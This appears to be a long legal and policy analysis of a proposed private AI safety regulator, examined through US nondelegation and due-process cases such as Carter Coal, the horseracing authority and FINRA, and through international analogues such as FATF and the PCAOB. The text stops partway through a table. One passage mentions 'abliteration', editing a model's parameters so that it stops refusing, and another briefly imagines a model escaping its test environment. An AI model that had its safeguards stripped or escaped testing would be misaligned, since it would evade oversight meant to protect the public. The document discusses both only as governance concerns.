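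The doctrine doesn't apply to SAFA as its organisers plan it. When a cloud host refuses to serve a developer on SAFA's advice, the host is using its own power over its own computers, not the government's. So a developer that wanted this protection from SAFA would first need the government to make SAFA more powerful. (English judicial review works in much the same way.)

### Two coal laws and a tobacco vote

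In 1935 Congress passed a law to stop a ruinous round of price and wage cuts in the coal industry. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half of the miners, the law would bind every producer that had accepted the industry's code to those hours. A producer that refused the code would pay a tax of 15 percent on its sales instead of 1.5 percent.

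In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours at their competitors' mines. *State of Oklahoma v. United States of America* (2025), a Sixth Circuit decision about horse racing, quotes the Court's description of this arrangement as "delegation in its most obnoxious form". An official is presumed to have no stake in the outcome, but the large producers could choose hours that suited their own mines and ruined a competitor's.

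Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law that also let a majority bind a minority. The Secretary of Agriculture could require government inspection of all tobacco sold at an auction market, but only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favour. The Court found no improper delegation, because Congress had written the rule itself and the growers decided only whether it would take effect.

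Meanwhile Congress had passed a second coal law. Boards of producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could now approve, reject or change them. The Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company, which hadn't accepted the new code, faced a tax of 19.5 percent on its sales. It sued and lost in 1940. The Supreme Court held that the law didn't entrust lawmaking to the industry, because the boards worked under the commission.

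Sunshine was under even more financial pressure to join than producers had been in 1936, so the Constitution evidently doesn't forbid binding the unwilling. The important difference was that a public body now had the final say over the terms. The Court had also become much friendlier to economic regulation by 1940, which may explain part of the change, but it has never overruled *Carter Coal*'s holding on private lawmaking. A statute that imposed SAFA's hypothetical sixty-day testing rule on Meta simply because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to it would look a lot like the first coal law.

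### When the regulator is also a competitor

Amtrak, the American passenger railway, runs most of its trains on tracks owned by freight railways. A 2008 law told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write punctuality standards together. If they couldn't agree, Amtrak could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would be final. A freight railway that made Amtrak's trains late by failing to give them priority might have to pay damages.

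The freight railways sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law in 2013 because it gave regulatory power to a private company. In 2015 the Supreme Court threw out that decision, holding that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose because Congress had created it and the president appointed most of its board.

But in 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck the law down again, this time under the Due Process Clause, which guarantees fair treatment by government. Amtrak competed with the freight railways for use of the tracks, and the law let it help write rules that favoured its own trains. The court held that a body with such an economic stake may not regulate its competitors, even if it is governmental.

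In 2018 the same court chose a narrower remedy. It removed the arbitrator and left the rest of the law in place, because without the arbitrator the Federal Railroad Administration could refuse any standard it disliked. Labeling SAFA public therefore wouldn't fix its conflict of interest, but giving a disinterested agency a veto might.

### Who makes the final decision?

The most recent Supreme Court case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. Each quarter a private company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the percentage of revenue that telephone companies must pay. If the fund needed $2.4 billion and the companies' relevant revenue was $8 billion, the rate would be 30 percent.

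The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement. The FCC appointed the private company's board and approved its budget, and the company had to follow the FCC's rules. The company made no policy and was, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic". Most importantly, its figures had no effect until the FCC accepted them.

The FCC didn't have to examine the figures closely. Under its own rules, a proposed rate takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, and the Court was satisfied that the FCC had a chance to revise the figures. This is encouraging for a supervised AI body, but only up to a point, because deciding how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to delay it is a policy choice rather than a calculation.

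### How Congress put horse racing under a private body

Until 2020, thirty-eight state systems regulated American horse racing, and a drug that was legal on race day in one state could be illegal in another. About 30 horses died at the Santa Anita track in California during a season that ended in June 2019. In March 2020, federal prosecutors charged 27 trainers, veterinarians and others over the doping of racehorses. Jockeys have died too, and the Sixth Circuit cited a count of 129 killed between 1940 and 2012.

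Congress responded with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, which put thoroughbred racing under one set of national rules. The Act gave a private non-profit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing those rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five of the Authority's nine directors must come from outside the horse industry, and a nominating committee picks them without government involvement. The industry funds the Authority through fees.

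Anyone who owns, trains, rides or treats a horse in the races the law covers must register with the racing authority and agree to obey its rules. The agreement resembles the take-it-or-leave-it consent that the English judges accepted from the Aga Khan, except that most of these people race horses for a living. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), courts haven't yet decided whether the agreement is voluntary enough to waive constitutional rights. By June 2026 the authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

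A separate private organisation tests the horses, investigates suspected doping and brings charges. A trainer who denies a charge goes to an arbitrator, and can then ask an administrative law judge, a government official who hears such disputes, to decide the case afresh. After that, the trainer can ask the FTC to review the case and then go to a federal court. A suspension normally stays in force throughout, so a trainer can miss a season's work even if the appeal succeeds.

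The rules are strict. The Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) describes a veterinarian who had two buckets of a banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban began. The authority accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban and forgotten about it, but still fined him $5,000 and barred him from practising for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

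#### The horseshoe problem

Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the Act and with rules it had already approved. When people objected to the racing authority's proposed limits on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's views on the subject. The authority, a private company, was therefore making federal policy that the FTC could not reject on its merits.

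In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that this was unconstitutional. Congress amended the Act within weeks. The FTC can now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, including those on horseshoes. Congress took that wording from the securities law under which the SEC supervises FINRA.

The amendment also gave the industry a public agency to blame for the rules. But outsiders have also challenged the authority under other kinds of law. The authority billed Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, about $2 million under a formula that charged more for races with bigger prizes. In April 2026 a district court held that the formula was arbitrary, as FBT Gibbons reported, and the authority has since switched to charging by the number of horses that start.

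### Where the two appeals courts part

After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider their decisions on the racing law. The Sixth Circuit, whose region includes Kentucky, upheld the law again on December 17, 2025. The Fifth Circuit ruled on June 11, 2026, that the authority may write rules but not enforce them.

The courts agree that a private body may draft the rules if the FTC can rewrite the draft on policy grounds. Texas pointed out that the FTC, unlike the FCC, doesn't appoint the private body's board or approve its budget. The Fifth Circuit thought this mattered much less than the FTC's control over the content of every rule.

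The Sixth and Fifth Circuits disagree about how early the FTC has to be involved in enforcement. The Sixth Circuit stressed that no penalty becomes final until the FTC has had a chance to review it afresh, and that officials can suspend a penalty in the meantime. The Fifth Circuit focused on what happens before that review. The private horseracing authority can search a barn, demand records and question people without asking the FTC. If the person then settles for a smaller fine, which the judges expected to happen often, the FTC may never examine the case.

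The courts also disagree over whether the FTC could solve this problem itself by making a rule that the authority must get permission first. The Sixth Circuit thought it could. The authority had proposed such a rule in September 2025, covering subpoenas and lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had divided enforcement between the FTC and the private bodies, and that an agency can't change a division Congress has made.

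The kind of lawsuit also mattered. Both cases were facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law in all its uses, not just as applied to one person. The Sixth Circuit said that a facial challenge fails if the law has some valid uses, and it gave the example of a jockey filmed whipping a horse too often. That case requires no subpoena or search, and the FTC can review the penalty in full. For the Fifth Circuit, such an example didn't answer the challenge, because the horsemen objected to a private body holding the power to enforce federal law, however gently it used that power.

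Finally, the Act lets the authority sue in federal court to stop a violation. The authority had never used this power, so the Sixth Circuit declined to rule on it separately. The Fifth Circuit treated the power as the clearest defect in the Act, because the FTC has no role in such a lawsuit before or after the authority files it.

The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about searches and lawsuits, because the FTC can't undo a search the way it can refund a fine. The court's argument about penalties is weaker, because a penalty that the FTC has suspended and reviewed from scratch is hardly unsupervised. Congress could remove most of the disagreement by requiring the FTC's prior approval by statute, as it already did for rules.

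The split isn't settled. The Eighth Circuit upheld the law in 2024, with one judge dissenting on enforcement, and had not issued a new decision by July 2026. Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling (Drummond, West and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The federal government responded in August, describing the authority as a private body that proposes rules and assists the FTC (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*). The authority has said it will also appeal the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

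The authority still operates in most of the country. The Fifth Circuit put its own decision on hold. The Supreme Court had done the same with an earlier version of that decision in October 2024, over Justice Jackson's dissent (*Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024)). Because of other litigation, nobody is enforcing the Act in Louisiana or West Virginia.

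### Can FINRA expel a firm before the SEC looks at the case?

These objections may also apply to FINRA, which has the same basic design as the racing authority but is much older. The Sixth Circuit pointed to a line of appeals court decisions upholding the arrangement, the earliest from 1952. But the Fifth Circuit observed that those cases were about the power to make rules, and none considered whether a private body may enforce federal law.

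Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, raised that question. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the firm expelled for mistreating customers, including by charging some of them $5,000 a month just to keep an account. Alpine appealed within FINRA. While the appeal was pending, FINRA's staff accused Alpine of continuing the same practices and began a fast-track case to expel it at once. Under FINRA's rules at the time, the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it.

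In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Alpine could not have recovered its business by winning at the SEC a year after being expelled. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't impose such a penalty on its own. The court let the fast-track hearing continue, although one judge would have stopped that too.

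The injunction was a preliminary order, which a court can issue when a party is likely to win. Alpine's lawsuit was dismissed in April 2026, so Alpine has no final judgment against FINRA. The decision has still been influential. It led FINRA to adopt a new procedure for expulsions, and the Sixth Circuit said that a company could bring a similar case if the racing authority forced it to shut down before the FTC could act.

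The SEC also controls FINRA more tightly than the FTC controls the racing authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's directors for cause and end its status as a regulator. The Fifth Circuit noted that the FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority, but said it wasn't deciding whether FINRA is constitutional.

### Do a private regulator's officials need a public appointment?

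A broader objection relies on the Appointments Clause. Under it, the president appoints the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. FINRA's officials go through none of these procedures.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argued in a 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* that FINRA is unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), writing for the foundation in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that a version of FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional for the same reason. FINRA examines firms, writes rules and enforces federal law, which are all uses of executive power, and only properly appointed officers may use that power. On this view, even excellent supervision wouldn't solve the problem, because the people using the power still wouldn't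 be properly appointed officers.

The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument against the racing authority, applying a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, did so to pursue public goals, and permanently kept the right to appoint most of its directors. The racing authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act passed, and the government appoints none of its directors, so the court held that it was private and that the Appointments Clause didn't apply.

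FINRA would probably pass the same test, since brokers founded its predecessor and the SEC doesn't choose its board. Morgan's side has some support in a 2007 opinion by Justice Department lawyers, who thought that anyone with significant and continuing government authority, including a private employee, needs a proper appointment. The Supreme Court could adopt that view, but even the Fifth Circuit, which has been the appeals court least willing to accept the racing authority's powers, thought existing precedent ruled the argument out.

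Congress could avoid the question by creating a body that counts as part of the government. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is private in name, but Congress created it in 2002 and the SEC appoints its five members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case, both sides accepted that it is part of the government for constitutional purposes. An AI body with publicly appointed directors would have a good answer to Morgan, though it would be much less of a self-regulatory organization. Its directors would also have to be removable in a way that respects the president's authority, and the accounting board lost part of the 2010 case on that point.

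#### Directors with a stake in the result

The horsemen also argued that the racing authority let people regulate their own competitors, which *Carter Coal* forbids. They lost because the Act's conflict-of-interest rules bar industry officials, people with a financial interest in the horses, and close relatives of either group from the independent seats. The horsemen's only evidence was the members' biographies, and the Fifth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that these didn't prove anyone had a financial interest in the outcome.

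A board of executives from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be far easier to challenge, because a rival that SAFA had ordered to delay a model could show which directors' companies would gain customers from the delay. SAFA's founders could keep some seats, as FINRA's members do, but people with no stake in the industry would need to hold a majority and decide cases about individual companies.

### Three positions on a FINRA for AI

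The most direct study of the question is *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. Its abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), first makes the case for delegation. Government has fewer AI experts than the labs, and its procedures are slow. The science of testing models needs more investment than existing public institutions are suited to provide. Other countries may also trust an independent evaluator more than an arm of the US government.

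Frazier takes this argument seriously but considers it incomplete, because private regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may underestimate. The horse racing cases show that the strongest reason to delegate, the agency's lack of expertise, is hard to reconcile with the legal requirement that the agency be able to overrule the experts.

Morgan thinks the Constitution rules out every arrangement between free markets and direct regulation. That conclusion depends on the Appointments Clause argument, which would also require abolishing FINRA. If that argument fails, the Constitution only limits how Congress can design the body.

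Defenders of a supervised SRO think those limits are manageable. Mark Thomas's version, as quoted by Morgan, has compulsory membership, industry funding, and an agency with "authority to direct or veto the SRO's actions". The SRO would enforce its own rules, and a company could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. The Sixth Circuit would probably accept this. Whether the Fifth Circuit would accept it depends on what "direct" means. The design would meet most of that court's objections if the agency could stop an investigation before it began, but it would have the same weakness as the racing Act if companies could only appeal afterwards.

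### Rules, inspections, penalties and exclusion

Suppose Congress made a supervised version of SAFA compulsory, and that body adopted the sixty-day rule. A developer that wanted to test for only thirty days could challenge the rule itself, a demand for its records, a fine, or an order keeping its model off the market. Its chances of winning would be quite different in each case.

The rule would be hardest to overturn if the supervising agency could change sixty days to thirty. Every appeals court that has considered the amended racing Act has accepted its rulemaking. Slightly weaker control might also be enough. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can't rewrite a rule for the power grid, but it can return one, and it can reject one on policy grounds, which the FTC couldn't do in 2022. Copying the SEC's power over FINRA would still be safer, because courts have tested it more often.

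The power to inspect is much less legally secure. The body might demand the developer's internal test results or access to the model's trained parameters, and a later appeal cannot undo the disclosure of a trade secret. The Fifth Circuit would want the agency to approve the demand first. The Sixth Circuit left open whether the constitutional limits on searches and forced testimony apply to investigations by a private body, so a careful statute would state that they do.

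A fine is somewhere in between. The body's position would be strongest if the developer owed nothing until the agency had reviewed the case from the beginning. Even then, the developer might claim the right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. That case involved a traditional kind of claim, and it's unclear whether the right would extend to a new duty to test AI models. Horsemen are already making jury-trial arguments against the racing authority.

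An order that keeps a model off the market is most vulnerable to challenge if it takes effect before the agency reviews it. A large company might survive the delay, but a start-up with a single product would be in much the same position as Alpine. If the body blocked a model for only sixty days and the agency took ninety to hear the appeal, the developer would serve the whole penalty before anyone could overturn it. The agency would therefore have to issue the order itself or confirm it within a few days.

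### What public control costs in speed

The features that make a private body lawful also slow it down. Suppose researchers discover on March 1 that a common way of prompting models defeats the standard test of whether a model will help with biological weapons. The private body writes a better test in two weeks. Under a timetable like the racing Act's, the agency would publish the draft and have sixty days to approve or reject it. If the agency took the full sixty days, the new test would take effect in mid-May, and developers could release several models under the old test before then.

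Requiring prior approval would hinder inspections more, because a body that suspects a model has escaped its test environment needs to see the logs the same day. The Fifth Circuit found that the racing Act lacked this approval step.

Congress could reduce the delay without giving up control. It could let a new test take effect after 14 days unless the agency objected, as the FCC does with telephone rates. In constitutional cases about rules, courts have mostly considered whether the agency could have rejected the rule, so silence might be enough, although silence would not give a state board antitrust immunity. For inspections, Congress could require an agency official to be on duty at all hours with the power to approve urgent demands, much as judges already approve search warrants for police by telephone.

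These arrangements all assume that the official understands the request. An agency that knew as much as the labs might not need a private body, but checking a proposed test takes fewer experts than inventing one, so a small, well-paid technical staff could probably do it. If Congress told CAISI to supervise a private regulator on top of its own testing but gave it no more money, the arrangement might satisfy a court but would do little to protect non-member companies.

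## Can an AI safety body bind foreign developers and users of open-weight models?

A statute could survive every challenge in American courts and still be unenforceable abroad. Congress can order Meta to hand over its test results, but it can't send an inspector to DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou. If a foreign developer has no American office, staff or bank account, a regulator has nothing to seize when the developer ignores a fine. The developer also can't vote for Congress, so it can fairly object that it had no say in the rule. The EU's AI Act partly addresses the lack of a local presence by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, though it exempts many open-weight developers.

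Rules are even harder to enforce for open-weight models. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A user in Ohio downloads it, removes the refusals on a private computer and passes the altered copy to a friend. The developer doesn't know about either person and can't switch off their copies.

Bodies in other fields have already had to deal with foreigners who ignore their rules. The Financial Action Task Force put pressure on foreign governments, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) controlled access to American investors.

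### A blacklist without a treaty

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its member governments, about thirty of them in 2000, agree on standards and check whether countries meet them. FATF has no founding treaty and can't fine anyone.

The members' own rules were of limited use while other countries had none. A criminal could avoid questions from a New York bank by moving the money through a Pacific island with no such checks. So in 2000 the FATF began examining non-member countries against 25 criteria, such as whether banks had to know who their customers were and whether officials helped foreign investigators. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, each government could comment on a draft report and discuss it face to face, but the FATF's members made the decision. They examined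 47 countries and territories and put 23 on a public list of non-cooperative ones, 15 in 2000 and 8 in 2001. The list included both Russia and Nauru, an island with about 10,000 people.

FATF members put pressure on listed places by telling their own banks to pay special attention to business with them. A bank in London had to ask extra questions and do extra paperwork for a transfer from Nauru, and might decide that such a small customer wasn't worth the trouble. If a government still did too little, the FATF could recommend harsher countermeasures, as it did against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar.

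Governments responded to the FATF's list of non-cooperative countries by changing their laws. The Philippines passed its first law against money laundering in September 2001, just before an FATF deadline. But passing a law wasn't enough to get a country off the list. *Three Caribbean islands named among ‘non-cooperative’ in money laundering fight* (Jamaica Observer, 2002) reported that 19 places were still on it in February 2002. The FATF was pleased that Hungary and St Kitts and Nevis had closed loopholes, but it wanted to see how they would put the laws into practice. Russia came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF a year later, and by October 2006 the list was empty.

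The FATF therefore changed the law in countries that had never agreed to its standards. It's less clear whether the FATF reduced money laundering. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that poor countries adopted the rules largely under pressure, and that there is little evidence the rules work.

Critics called the FATF's list illegitimate because its members wrote the criteria, applied them to non-members and never listed one of themselves. The members' own controls weren't obviously better, either. Sharman found it easier to buy anonymous shell companies in the United States and Britain, both members, than in several notorious tax havens. The International Monetary Fund disliked the coercion, and in 2002 the FATF agreed to hold off new reviews while the fund and the World Bank tried a more cooperative method. The FATF has since improved its lists by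 including members, such as Turkey and South Africa.

IFC Review's *How Credible Are Tax Haven Blacklists?* concludes that blacklists in general can work if they threaten painful sanctions, even when people think they lack legitimacy. An AI body with a powerful enough blacklist might therefore never have much reason to become fair.

### Chinese auditors and American stock exchanges

A statute gives the PCAOB authority over foreign auditors. If a company sells shares in New York, its auditor must register with the board and open its files to inspectors, even if the auditor is in Shanghai.

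China refused to allow these inspections for more than a decade. Its officials said that audit papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspectors would infringe Chinese sovereignty. The board could have cancelled the auditors' registrations, but the threat wasn't believable because many listed companies would then have had no lawful auditor and American shareholders would have lost money.

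In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented sales, later found to total roughly $300 million. That December, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. According to a notice reproduced by Justia (2021), the Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting auditors completely, and the SEC must then act on that determination. If the PCAOB was shut out for three years in a row, which Congress later shortened to two, the SEC had to ban trading in the affected companies' shares. Because the ban was mandatory, China had more reason to take the threat seriously.

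The board determined in December 2021 that it couldn't inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. In August 2022 it signed an agreement with Chinese regulators, and its inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the files of two firms. They found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they looked at. In December 2022 the board said it had complete access and withdrew its earlier determinations, which lifted the threat of delisting from hundreds of Chinese companies. It said the access was possible only because of "the leverage Congress created", according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

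The leverage did not work on every company. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A condition on market access works on companies that value access more than secrecy, and those with the most sensitive secrets may leave the market instead.

The access is not secure either. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the board's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited mainland China and Hong Kong that October to meet regulators (PCAOB, 2026, *All Updates and News Releases*).

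The board has become weaker. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Ellis (2026) complained in *When will the PCAOB publish another Canadian audit inspection report?* that by mid-May 2026 the board had suffered large budget cuts and hadn't published any inspection reports on Canadian firms that year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to overlook failings at the largest firms. The board has the same statutory power over foreign auditors as before, but how hard it uses that power depends on American politics, in which those auditors have no say.

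### Foreign developers without a vote

Mark Thomas's plan for a supervised body resembles the PCAOB's arrangement. A foreign developer would have to meet the body's rules to reach American customers through cloud hosts or resellers, but it would have no vote or board seat. Thomas argues foreign nationals can't get the security clearances that some tests require. He also thinks Congress would never, and should never, let a Chinese company help write rules for the American market or probe the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they didn't help write.

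The comparison with stock exchanges is only partly fair, because the New York Stock Exchange doesn't compete with Luckin Coffee, whereas the body that certified a closed model from Alibaba would have Alibaba's competitors on its board. Thomas's majority of independent directors would help, and so would an appeal to the supervising agency, if foreign developers could use it. He describes the appeal as open to members and doesn't say whether anyone else may use it. Letting foreign developers appeal and comment on draft rules would take little effort, since neither requires a security clearance.

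Foreign developers would also help pay for the body, without being represented in it. Thomas would fund it through a charge on companies that sell computing power, and those companies would pass the charge on to all their customers, including those running foreign and open-weight models on American machines.

Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes rules that could cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. Models would eventually have to pass the body's tests to be deployed in the United States. The proposal would put open-source representatives on the board and exempt models below the frontier, such as a small model published by a university.

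ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that it's unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, except to gain access to the American market. That access is reason enough for a company that sells to American banks, but it matters much less to a developer that earns its money in China and gives its models away everywhere else.

Thomas admits that no block will stop a determined user. He expects the rules to cover businesses better than individuals, and argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. His argument is plausible for accidents, such as a bank's agent leaking customer records. It is much less convincing for deliberate attacks, because a person planning one can avoid any supplier that checks.

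Sam Altman's idea is closer to the FATF. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a US-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Putting pressure on governments makes sense because they can enforce rules on developers in their own countries. But the FATF's members had most of the banks that other countries needed. Cutting a country off from American models could push it towards Chinese open-weight ones, which the forum would be least able to control.

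### A registry for models that anyone can download

A developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay for American tests, so Thomas would regulate the businesses that deploy it. The supervising agency could keep a public registry of open-weight models that it had tested at public expense, and American businesses could deploy only models on the registry. If a model failed, somebody could propose a fix and pay for a second test. Each deployer would have to attest, under penalty, that it hadn't retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

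A hospital-software firm that wants to use an Alibaba model could comply with little effort by looking up the model in the registry and signing the attestation. A public agency makes the decision instead of Alibaba's competitors, which addresses much of the "cartel" complaint. The firm's main worry would be delay. If tests take two months and good open models appear every few weeks, the registry will always be a version or two behind, while a closed developer can arrange its tests before release.

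The registry's weakness is that it takes effect after publication. Suppose the agency clears a model in March, and in June researchers discover a way of prompting it that produces useful instructions for making a pathogen. The agency can remove the model from the registry, and hospitals and cloud hosts will drop it, but everyone who downloaded it still has it. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (July 2026), Hassabis warned that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. His proposed standards body couldn't do much about such a model if its developer didn't care about American approval.

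Users can also modify the models they download. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in November, acknowledges the risk from "abliteration", a way of editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. Cloud providers offer some control, because most people would have to rent hardware to run the largest open models. But a provider that rents out bare machines usually can't tell which model a customer is running without looking through the customer's files.

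A careful tester would therefore have to examine an open model with its safeguards removed. A closed model could pass with its safeguards on, since the developer can keep them in place. An open model might then fail when an equally capable closed model passes.

That is the serious version of the charge that these rules would shut out Chinese and open-weight competitors. The proposals come from companies that lose sales to free models. Axios also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face a much steeper climb. Still, the stricter test follows from a real difference in what the developer can do after release. It would be defensible for dangers such as biological weapons if the agency published its criteria and held an open model from Nvidia to the same standard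 as one from Alibaba. If the agency used the stricter test for milder harms, or only for Chinese models, it would be hard to explain as anything but protection for American sellers. (The United States may have separate reasons to distrust Chinese software in a government office, but those call for separate rules.)

### Whose tests should count?

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that governments sign reciprocity agreements to avoid regulating foreigners directly. A model verified by the American body would automatically count as verified in the partner countries. Thomas calls reciprocity the durable solution. Each country would test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. Mistral, for example, would take one set of tests instead of a dozen, and it would answer to French officials, who can visit its offices and whom French voters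 can remove.

The arrangement would be only as reliable as its least careful tester. If one partner tests for sixty days and another for a week, developers have a reason to launch from the second country. Aviation regulators relied heavily on each other's certificates until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Inquiries found that American officials had left much of the checking to Boeing, and Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before the plane could fly there again. Partners in an AI agreement would need the same right to stop relying on each other, and would preferably use it before a disaster happened.

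Google's plan also favors the United States over other countries. Its paper explains how American approvals would work abroad but says little about foreign approvals in the United States. Google hopes that the American body "could set the global benchmark". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry as the arbiter of international standards.

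Most countries have no frontier developer to test, so they would rely on others to choose which risks to test for and to judge the models. Google wants frontier tests to concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, complains that a US-focused body can't deal with frontier AI from elsewhere, and that Google mentions this difficulty without resolving it.

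Mutual recognition would probably begin among allies, whose developers are already the easiest to reach. China would be the obvious gap, because the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept the word of each other's regulators that a model, such as one of DeepSeek's, is safe.

### What the international groups claim

The closest thing to an international testing body is a network of government institutes, which includes CAISI and the British AI Security Institute. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and planned joint research, shared testing methods and guidance, but claimed no power over developers or other countries.

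The network has since become more narrowly technical. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It finished its first guidance in July 2026, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported. The guidance advises independent evaluators on running automatically graded tests. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, which are most of the tests a regulator would need before keeping a model off the market.

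Even this modest guidance isn't neutral between countries. It builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Outside developers can ignore the guidance for now, but if a government or a large customer copied it into a contract, a Chinese or Indian developer would have to meet a standard that its own government had no part in writing.

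National leaders have asked for stronger measures. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The version published on September 21 had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries.

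The signatories don't claim that signing binds anyone. They would need national laws for the tests and the agreement of other states for the institution. The United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, hadn't signed by September 22, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India.

In November, Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration, which cites the September statement as part of its groundwork. Cohere, whose chief executive had accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel, signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere evidently doesn't object to common safety commitments when governments and smaller developers take part. The signatories promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each country keeps the final say over its own territory. They also commit to sharing information,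 reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems, but leave open whether this needs a new mechanism for cooperation.

Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris. China also remains outside the institutes' network and has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, as ITPro reported. According to Autonomous Signal's *The Governance Architecture Race* (2026), China wants the organisation to have its headquarters in Shanghai and an agenda drafted in Beijing. American developers would then face rules from a body they didn't design.

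## When is statutory authority necessary, and what should the statute say?

A safety body needs a statute for some of its powers over non-members, but not all. It can publish a critical report on any model it can access without one. But it needs a statute to force a developer that never joined to open its files, because an agreement among other companies can't give it that power.

### Six powers and what each requires

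| Power | Can it rest on agreement? | Review an outsider should get |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Yes, and it often needs no agreement at all | A chance to reply before publication |
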